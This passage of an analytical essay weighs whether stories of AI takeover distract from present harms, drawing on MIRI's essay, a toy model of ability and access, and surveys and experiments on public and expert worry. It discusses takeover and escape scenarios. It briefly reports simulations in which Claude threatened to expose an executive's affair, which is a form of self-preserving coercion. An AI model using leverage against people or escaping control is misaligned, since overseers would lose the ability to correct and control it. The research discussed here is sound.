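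The claim that integration comes first is clearest in *Takeover Not Required*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in March 2025 in a series whose contributors speak only for themselves. It says that early safety researchers used to argue about how strictly AI companies would isolate a powerful system, and assumed that nobody would be reckless enough to connect one to the open internet. Companies then connected their models to every tool they could, because this saved money and improved results.

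The essay concludes from this that the first AI capable of threatening humanity would probably already be running large parts of the economy, because businesses want the most capable system available and connect it to whatever it can improve. The AI would not need to seize control, because humans "will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically".

Caution would not last. For example, two investment firms might use equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, and the other simply follows the AI's advice. Once the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more. Removing an AI also becomes hard. If a hospital's AI raises the number of lives saved each week from 100 to 200, anyone who proposes removing it is proposing to let 100 more patients die each week.

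In its essay, MIRI doubts that people would agree on a shutdown even in an emergency. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. MIRI admits that survival is a much stronger reason than a tribute to an inventor, but people would first have to agree that their survival was at stake.

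All this supports the critics' view of where the danger lies, but most of them would not choose the essay's remedy. The essay mentions that MIRI's main aim is to convince humanity to stop making AI systems more powerful, and it ends by calling for international coordination that does not yet exist. It doesn't advise the hospital or the investment firm on which decisions to leave to people, and it predicts that careless competitors would beat any firm that kept control of its AI.

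That prediction is a reason to doubt voluntary restraint, but it also supports rules that bind a whole industry. If every trading firm had to be able to explain its trades, a firm would lose much less by being careful. If a hospital had to keep enough trained staff to manage without AI, it could switch the AI off with fewer deaths. Firms in countries without such rules might still pull ahead, but a halt to development has the same problem.

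Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal has a similar gap. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of their 2025 book, quotes an online appendix in which they propose halting the development of more advanced AI but leaving current tools in use. ChatGPT "wouldn't have to go away", they write, and people could keep working out how to fit it into their lives and the economy. The halt would limit how capable AI becomes, but existing AI would continue to spread through companies and public services.

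### A toy example

Some invented numbers show what a regulator can and cannot learn from the lower bound. Suppose that an AI can take over once its ability multiplied by its access reaches 100. Ability starts at 1 and doubles every year. A lone AI has an access of 1, so it needs an ability of 100, which it reaches after about 6.6 years (log₂ 100). An integrated system has an access of 20, so it needs an ability of only 5, which it reaches after about 2.3 years.

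By setting a lower bound on danger, the lone case thus sets an upper bound on the ability that takeover requires. It shows that an ability of 100 is enough, but not that 50 is safe. A regulator that tested each model in isolation, and stepped in only when a model could take over from an email account, would act more than four years too late for the integrated system.

The delay depends only on how much more access the integrated system has and how fast ability grows, not on how hard takeover is. If takeover required a score of 1,000 instead of 100, both dates would come 3.3 years later and the delay would stay the same.

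| Ability doubles every | Lone AI (access 1) | Integrated system (access 20) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | 6.6 years | 2.3 years | 4.3 years |
| three months | 20 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| week | 6.6 weeks | 2.3 weeks | 4.3 weeks |

Much of the disagreement over where to put safeguards is about which row of this table is closest to the truth. If ability grows slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, restricting access can delay the danger by years, giving people time to improve their defences. The same restriction delays it by only a month if ability doubles every week, which makes it easier to see why Yudkowsky and Soares would rather stop development altogether.

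In the example, supervision reduces effective access. If auditors and spending limits cut the integrated system's access from 20 to 4, takeover becomes possible after 4.6 years instead of 2.3. If they cut it to 0.5, takeover becomes possible after 7.6 years, a year later than for the lone AI. The hidden premise is then false, because the AI with official permissions is less dangerous than the one without them.

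With these numbers, a halt to development could still fail if integration continues. Suppose everyone stops after two years, when ability has reached 4. A system with an access of 20 then scores 80, below the threshold. But if companies keep adding permissions until its access reaches 25, takeover becomes possible without anyone having trained a new model. To be safe, a halt has to come early enough that no plausible amount of access would make takeover possible, or it has to include a limit on access. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop at once and evidently think current systems aren't yet able enough to take over with any plausible amount of access.

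Multiplication is a crude way to combine the two quantities. Taken literally, the formula implies that an AI with an ability of 1 could take over if someone gave it an access of 100. But a system that can't form a plan would not conquer the world, however many drones it controlled. It might cause a terrible accident with them, which is a different kind of danger that the example leaves out.

### Implication and attention

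The a fortiori argument about what the story implies doesn't answer the distraction charge, which is about what people do after hearing it. People can easily miss an implication. If a burglar can pick the lock on a front door, he can certainly climb through an open window. But someone who hears a story about lock-picking may well buy a better lock and leave the window open, even though the storyteller never denied that open windows are dangerous.

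It is uncertain whether readers of AI stories behave like this, but writers who imagine different scenarios clearly propose different rules. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier argued that even mildly different takeover stories "suggest substantively different research and policy agendas". Her example is Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. She traced it to their belief that the danger will come from one superintelligence that other systems cannot monitor or counter.

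*Contra Collier on IABIED* rejects this reading. It points out that the book allows for thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for a suitable day to strike, and that Sable's limited ability to improve itself was a deliberate choice. The second point applies the lower-bound argument to ability. If humanity loses even to a limited AI, it would also lose to one that improved itself overnight.

This answers the accusation that Yudkowsky and Soares care about only one scenario. But it does not answer Collier's point about policy, because limits on GPUs restrict how capable AI becomes but not what people let it control. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably reply that they don't need restrictions on what AI controls if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, but anyone who expects the halt to fail or come late does need them.

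### Readers who reject the story

A defender who argues from the hardest case also chooses the case that people find hardest to believe. Suppose a reader decides that no AI could build a weapon by emailing a protein company. The reader has rejected the first premise of the a fortiori argument but has learned nothing about an AI that already controls weapons. If the story of the lone AI was the only argument for danger the reader had met, they might naturally but mistakenly conclude that the integrated AI is safe too.

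Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence necessarily brings greater power. If he is right, a very clever machine with no resources might achieve very little. But his argument is much less reassuring about a machine of ordinary cleverness that an army has already given power.

Karnofsky seems to have anticipated this problem. He summarised the usual case, in which a superintelligence wins by hacking, manipulating people and inventing new technology, and told readers who already found it convincing that they could skip ahead. For everyone else he added the scenario with hundreds of millions of AIs of merely human ability. Its persuasiveness does not depend on the first scenario, so a reader who dismisses nanotechnology still has to answer the second.

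Collier shows that readers can separate the two cases. She doubts that one AI will suddenly improve itself beyond all human control, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares fail to justify that part of their argument. She still says she seriously worries about superintelligence, and writes that AIs stand a real chance of taking over as they become more capable and "more deeply integrated into our economies and militaries". But she had read years of specialist debate before reading the book, so she is weak evidence of how a newcomer would react.

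### Harm without a takeover

The lower-bound argument covers only takeover by an AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover as one of many challenges, along with new weapons such as drone swarms and the question of what rights digital beings should have. An AI that always obeyed its owner would pose no risk of taking over by itself, so the argument doesn't cover what that owner might do with it.

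The argument also doesn't cover gradual damage. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished two ways AI might permanently ruin humanity's prospects. On the "decisive" path, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. On the "accumulative" path, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

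She illustrated the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040 in which no AI seeks to rule the world or needs the ability to. By then AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Criminals routinely hack household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

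Every one of these systems would count as harmless in the toy example, because none comes near the threshold for takeover. But testing each system separately would miss the danger in Kasirzadeh's account, which comes from their combined effects. She therefore proposes different safeguards for the two paths. She recommends central control of advanced AI development for the decisive path, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. For the accumulative path, she wants a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system.

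The claim that recovery would be impossible is a weak point in the scenario. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere within months. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world largely recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a worldwide shock would be permanent.

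Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, made a more modest claim that avoids this difficulty. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to deal with, without necessarily being one itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. They argued that AI that already existed in 2022 could be a risk factor too. If recommendation algorithms spread falsehoods about vaccines, people might respond worse to a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19.

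Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram of these connections and found that tension between states mattered most, since it affected five of the six sources of existential risk they considered. Surveillance of citizens affected only one, the risk of a permanent repressive regime. The number of links is weak evidence of how large each effect is, and they call these comparisons highly uncertain. Their paper therefore shows how AI in use could raise existential risk, but not by how much.

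Karnofsky explained in 2022 why he ranked such problems lower. He agreed that mass unemployment, propaganda and social injustice were real concerns, but noted that civilisation had come through world wars and enormous social changes without seeming close to collapse. If such concerns had been the worst dangers from AI, he would probably have gone on working to help people in poor countries. He expected AI to be used throughout the economy and described in detail how that could lead to takeover, yet he still gave less of his own attention to its lesser harms. He based that choice on his view of how robust civilisation is, which Kasirzadeh disputes and which does not depend on stories of a lone AI.

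### When the lone AI is a forecast

Some people tell the story because they expect it to come true. Yudkowsky called the single seed AI the most likely course of events in 2001, and *Contra Collier on IABIED* guesses that he still expects by default that the first AI to pull ahead could seize everything. The appendix to his book with Soares is less definite, saying it is hard to tell whether one dominant AI will emerge. Unlike a lower bound, a forecast makes a claim about how likely the lone case is, so it needs evidence.

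Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes the forecast openly. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira says that Byrnes puts the probability of doom at 90% but does not expect it to come from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Byrnes thinks they will stop improving before they become truly dangerous. He expects the threat to come from a future kind of AI that learns the way a human brain does.

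In 2025, Byrnes described how he expects this to happen. A small group finds the new method, which could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like a single gaming GPU. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence takes perhaps 30 person-years of research at most, over no more than about two years. So the developers may still be testing the system, before anyone has deployed it, when it becomes superintelligent. It would then escape into a world much like today's.

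If Byrnes is right, restricting what deployed AI may do would offer little protection, because the dangerous system would never have been deployed. MIRI's essay would also be wrong to claim that the most dangerous AI will probably already be running much of the economy. Byrnes even makes a kind of distraction charge in reverse, complaining that the public campaign against dangerous AI concentrates too much on language models, which lets researchers working on more dangerous methods present their work as the safe alternative.

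Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet people with that design invented farming, science and rockets. So a compact and very powerful way of learning exists, and AI researchers have not yet found it. This is a good reason to think that a better method is possible, but a weaker reason to expect a jump to superintelligence within two years. People had modern brains for many thousands of years before anyone farmed, which suggests that they achieved little with them until large populations had built up knowledge to pass on. Byrnes would answer that machines can run faster than brains and copy what they learn, so they need not repeat that history.

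He also expected language models to remain an everyday research aid, like a search engine. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The estimate does not rule out a more efficient method, and AI systems that do research might help people find one sooner. But such a method is now less likely to arrive in a world like that of 2025, because other capable AIs would by then be at work in much of the economy.

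## Experiments and surveys on what people worry about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, which tested whether such narratives reduce public concern about AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, including the distraction hypothesis, which made it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

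### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi gave each person in the main groups five news headlines with short lead texts. One group read only about existential risk, one only about present harms ("immediate risks" in the paper) and one only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style and political slant consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

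Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In Study 1, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this "capability" question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. In Study 2, in May 2024, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately about an outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In Study 3, in June 2024, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

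The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Existential risks, capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
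| Present harms, capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Present harms, capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Present harms, capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Present harms, likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Present harms, likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Present harms, impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
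| Present harms, impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. With 69 tests and the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would fall below the threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of tests.

The headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of present harms on the same question did not fall. They rose in Study 1, and the smaller rises in Study 3 could be due to chance. People in Study 3 also considered present harms more likely than existential catastrophe and rated the impact of the two about equally. The control group read nothing, so the rise in Study 1 might have come from reading any alarming news about AI.

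Even so, present harms' lead over existential risks narrowed by 0.10 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.13 in Study 3. If a government divided a fixed budget in proportion to such ratings, present harms would get a slightly smaller share, even though worry about them had not fallen.

### The result that did not repeat

In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as critics would predict. The adjusted P value of 0.051 narrowly missed the conventional threshold of 0.05, but the evidence is about as strong as it would be at 0.049.

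In Study 3, Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The estimate was a rise of 0.11, with a P value of 0.45. The data are compatible with zero but also with other values, so this result doesn't prove that the headlines had no effect. A P value of 0.45 puts an estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.11 / 0.755, or 0.146. The 95% interval is then 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or roughly −0.18 to 0.40. Hoes and Gilardi did not report this interval, which is calculated here from the rounded figures in their article.

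So the headlines might have lowered the perceived impact of present harms by up to 0.18 points, or raised it by up to about twice that. A fall of 0.18 is small on a ten-point scale, and the interval excludes a fall as large as the 0.42 in Study 2, so Study 3 is good evidence against a large immediate effect. But the headlines also had only a small effect on views of their own subject, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.31 points. A fall of 0.18 would be more than half that size, and stronger or repeated exposure might increase both effects.

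Chance alone does not easily explain the difference between the two studies. The unadjusted P value in Study 2 was below 0.005, so the upper end of its 95% interval can be no higher than about −0.13, and the two intervals barely overlap. Half the people in Study 2 were British, while those in Study 3 were American. People in Study 2 also rated only one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference could matter. Someone who has just read about extinction and then judges a single present harm may well compare the two, and the comparison may fade over a longer list of harms.

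### What the experiments leave open

Some readers considered the paper nearly definitive. They reasoned that giving people a new reason to fear AI was unlikely to make them worry less about its other risks. When the paper came out, Arvind Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

The capability ratings in Study 1 fit this reasoning, but the impact ratings in Study 2 do not, and Study 3 found no clear spillover in either direction. In a University of Zurich press release, Emma Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

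The experiments used headlines about existential risk in general, so they can't show whether a story about a machine that escapes with no resources has its own effect, such as making people think of containment. Participants also read the headlines once, in a few minutes, whereas readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spend hours on Sable's story.

The participants were members of the public, who do not award grants or draft laws. In their September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues conclude that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals. They regard the effect on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question. A ministry could neglect hiring software because its few AI specialists were all working on runaway systems, even if they all still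 worried about bias.

### Limited worry or limited attention

The claim that takeover stories are a distraction resembles an older idea from the psychologist Elke Weber, the "finite pool of worry". It holds that people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat leaves them less worried about others. On this view, people who become frightened of an AI takeover should worry less about deepfakes.

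The best evidence that one worry can draw attention away from another comes from climate research during the pandemic. *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (Stony Brook Medicine, 2022) reports that Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh analysed nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021. When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, although Twitter had more daily users than before. Their climate tweets also expressed less fear and anger.

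Surveys that asked people directly about their worries have mostly found little sign that one worry displaces another. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. It found little evidence that their concern about climate change had fallen, and they considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19 even during the pandemic.

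A team that included Bosetti and Weber compared the finite pool of worry with a second hypothesis, a finite pool of attention. They wrote that nobody had yet found conclusive evidence for the finite pool of worry, which Weber had helped develop. Sisco (2020), a poster of early results from the same project, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not. Worry about climate change even tended to rise along with worry about the virus.

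That last result fits a rival theory, which predicts that worry about one danger spreads to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) calls this affect generalisation and describes the earlier evidence for it as mixed. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025) also describes the evidence as mixed, and cites research showing that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts.

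Stories of AI takeover could draw people's attention away from present harms without making them less worried about those harms, if attention is limited but worry is not. Hoes and Gilardi's three main questions would not detect this, because they measured what people believed about AI's dangers, not how much time people gave to each. A better test would record which subject people chose when deciding what to read next or when given one letter to write to a legislator.

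The comparison with the pandemic is limited, though, because COVID-19 disrupted daily life for months and was a separate subject from climate change. Someone who becomes interested in AI through a takeover story may go on to read about deepfakes, so attention to both could grow.

### Longer texts and a live audience

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger treatment. It mainly studied whether human-like descriptions of AI change people's views, but one group read excerpts from three articles about AI's dangers: an overview of catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. All 97 people in the final sample had passed a reading test, and they answered questions before and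 after reading.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another and, unlike P values, can support the claim that nothing changed. Readers came to see AI's effect on society as worse, and the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. The data fitted no change about three times better than a change for how much blame developers deserve when AI causes harm, and seven times better for the replacement of human workers. So the articles worsened people's general view of AI without leading them to excuse the companies that build it or to stop expecting it to take over human work, although the evidence on blame is only modest.

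The articles also reduced confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. This fits poorly with the critics' account, in which people who accept the takeover story rely on pre-release tests for safety. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the second set may have drawn more pessimistic answers whatever people had read. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times. There was no control group for these readers, and the result on fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though the articles dealt with that danger.

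*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk presenting the argument of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, followed by a longer conversation in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if its development continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

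Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience was already unusually worried, the study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its co-authors. The survey suggests that the book's argument can persuade people who are new to it. But it included no question about present harms, so even if the whole rise was genuine, it does not show that their concern came at the expense of anything else.

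### Which messages move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by contacting a representative, rather than which dangers worried them. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed each person 15 sets of four. Each person picked the most and the least compelling message in each set.

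Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst of the six themes for most groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. Because people had to choose between messages, the scores measure only relative appeal. A message that loses to one about children can still move people when they see it alone, as newspaper readers usually do.

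Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches as a rough measure of attention. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the 2023 statement on extinction and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose with news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. In this case, a harm from AI already in use seems to have drawn public interest to regulation when years of warnings about extinction had not. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting interest.

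These findings make it unlikely that stories of extinction have captured the general public's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and organised interests largely decide policy. In their earlier survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health. Stories of extinction could therefore still influence governments by persuading a few officials, even if most voters are indifferent.

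Their advice counts against the idea that people worried about extinction and people worried about AI already in use form two rival camps. They take the risk of extinction seriously, and recommend campaigning on jobs and children because the resulting laws, such as compulsory testing and independent audits, could also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such campaigns might produce little more than parental controls on chatbots.

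### What experts worry about

AI researchers, who are closer than the public to important decisions about AI, rarely name existential risk as their main worry. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%).

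The 3% figure probably understates concern about takeover, because O'Donovan and colleagues separately counted another 4% who named alignment and control. Fewer than one in twelve of those invited completed the survey, and their answers predate the AI agents of 2026. The question also allowed only one answer, so the survey didn't record what people would have put second.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Each of the 272 participants chose the three risks, from a list of 24, that most concerned them for the next five years. If they had spread their choices evenly, 12.5% of participants would have chosen each risk.

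| Risk | Share of experts with it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

No single fear dominates the list, and most of the items concern what people do with AI. "Weapons and cyberattacks" means people using AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" is closest to the story of a lone AI taking over, because it includes deception and an AI copying itself, but it also covers misuse and accidents. The five-year limit would have discouraged anyone who expects a takeover later than that from choosing "Dangerous capabilities".

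These experts treated catastrophe and AI in use as overlapping subjects. They estimated a 12.8% chance that false information, which most people would call a present harm, would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new precautions. For dangerous capabilities, they put the chance at 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. A very expensive software failure could therefore qualify, and the figures are weak evidence about extinction. Still, an expert who fears a catastrophe from false information has no reason to choose between preventing catastrophes and governing AI in use.

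In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, to examine the beliefs behind their disagreement about existential risk. They tended to see AI either as a controllable tool that people could always switch off or as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who saw it as a tool generally knew less about AI safety theory. Field suggests that this unfamiliarity may explain some of their scepticism, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about safety.

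The two groups overlapped more than their labels suggest. In the main results, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Many critics of takeover stories hold a similar pair of views.

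Field also had the experts read one of four short texts. These included a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid forecast of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. Their views barely changed, whichever text they read. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, too few to detect small effects. Only about 10% of those Field invited had taken part. But if one short text rarely changes an expert's mind, experiments like this won't detect any influence that works over years, such as a student choosing a research field after reading Bostrom.

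## What counts of published papers show about research

If stories of AI takeover have drawn researchers away from AI already in use, there should be few papers on AI in use and many on containing machines that do not exist. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 sorted AI papers by subject and counted them. None measured the influence of any story, so they can show only whether research fits this pattern. The studies found few papers on AI in use, but hardly any on containment either.

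### A falling share of a growing field

A subject's share of published papers can fall even as the number of papers on it grows. If papers on present harms double from 100 to 200 while other safety papers rise from 50 to 300, the share on present harms falls from 67% to 40%.

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics and society. A language model sorted the papers by main subject, and a second pass removed those that mentioned ethics or safety only in passing. "Ethics" meant harm that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. "Safety" meant aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems to prevent misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.

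| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Ethics as a share of the two combined | 90% | 49% |
| Ethics as a share of all accepted papers | 4.6% | 6.0% |

Ethics papers fell from nine-tenths of all ethics and safety papers to about half, but their number almost quadrupled. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so if ethics had only kept pace, there would have been about 920 ethics papers in 2025, 290 fewer than there were. The growth in safety's share of all conference papers came from the rest of machine learning, as papers mainly about neither subject fell from 95% to 88%.

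The timing also gives little support to the idea that safety research crowds out ethics research. Safety papers jumped from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. If the two subjects had been competing for the same researchers or conference places, ethics' share of all papers should have dipped at about that time, but it stayed at roughly 5% to 7% throughout. Silva was mainly interested in whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that it almost never does, since only eight of 2,182 safety papers mention race. But ethics papers focused on race grew from 17 to 69 over the same years, keeping pace with ethics papers as a whole.

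Critics can point to the seven technical conferences, where ethics had slipped to 4.2% of papers by 2025 while safety had reached 6.4%. Ethics research might also have grown even faster without the boom in safety research.

How far safety research has caught up with ethics research depends on what counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. That left 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both. The two fields are almost equal by this count, whereas Silva found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the same period.

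Silva compared the two classifications on papers that appeared in both collections. The classifications matched for 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers, but only 27% of their safety papers met Silva's definition of safety. Silva put another 31% under the reliability of ordinary models and 32% under general machine learning. A paper on making an image classifier more accurate on blurred photographs, for example, might count as safety research in one study but not the other. Any claim that safety research has overtaken or dwarfs ethics research therefore needs a definition of safety.

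### How few papers study AI in use

Ethics research can grow without any growth in research on deployed AI. Privacy accounts for over a fifth of the ethics papers in Silva's count, and a paper proposing a new mathematical measure of fairness counts as ethics whether or not anyone uses the measure. The distraction charge is mainly about post-deployment research, which examines how AI systems behave and what effects they have once they are in use.

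Silva also recorded what kinds of methods and evidence each paper used. One paper could use several.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The 0.8% amounts to about 17 papers in six years, and the 0.4% to about nine, out of more than 2,000. The sorting rules partly explain why these numbers are so small. Silva's definition of ethics covers discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions, usually in systems that are in use or could be. Under these rules, a study of how a bank's AI treats its customers would probably count as an ethics paper, whatever the researcher called it.

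This objection applies less to the ethics papers, yet fewer than one in twenty of them drew on a deployed system. Across both fields, about 220 of 6,408 papers did, or 3.4%. The true figure may be higher, because Silva's language model read only titles and abstracts, and the collection excluded journals, workshops, preprints and industry reports. A hospital trial of an AI, for example, would be more likely to appear in a medical journal than at a machine-learning conference.

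*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It covered 9,439 papers published between January 2020 and March 2025. A keyword search followed by a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model then sorted into eight subjects. The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models. Work on ethics and bias came mostly from the universities.

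In a separate search, Strauss and colleagues looked for papers on high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These made up only 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578), with credit for joint papers divided among the authors' institutions. The totals include all the generative AI papers in the sample, most of which are not about safety, so the percentages are not shares of safety research.

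The search terms were also narrow. For medicine, they covered hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, so an abstract that mentioned only patients or diagnosis would not have matched. But any abstract containing the word "financial" counted towards finance, even if the model had never been used outside a laboratory. The percentages could therefore be too low or too high, and are a rough guide at best.

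Only six company papers and 16 university papers matched terms such as persuasion, flattery and addictiveness, and none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, so the sample contains very little work on the defences outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

The gap may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Strauss and colleagues treated testing as work done before deployment, but two language models they used to examine the testing papers classified roughly 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with AI in use. The collection also ends in March 2025, well before companies began selling agents like OpenAI's Dots. Strauss and colleagues found almost no research on the safety of agents, but that may have changed since.

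### Studying a model and containing one

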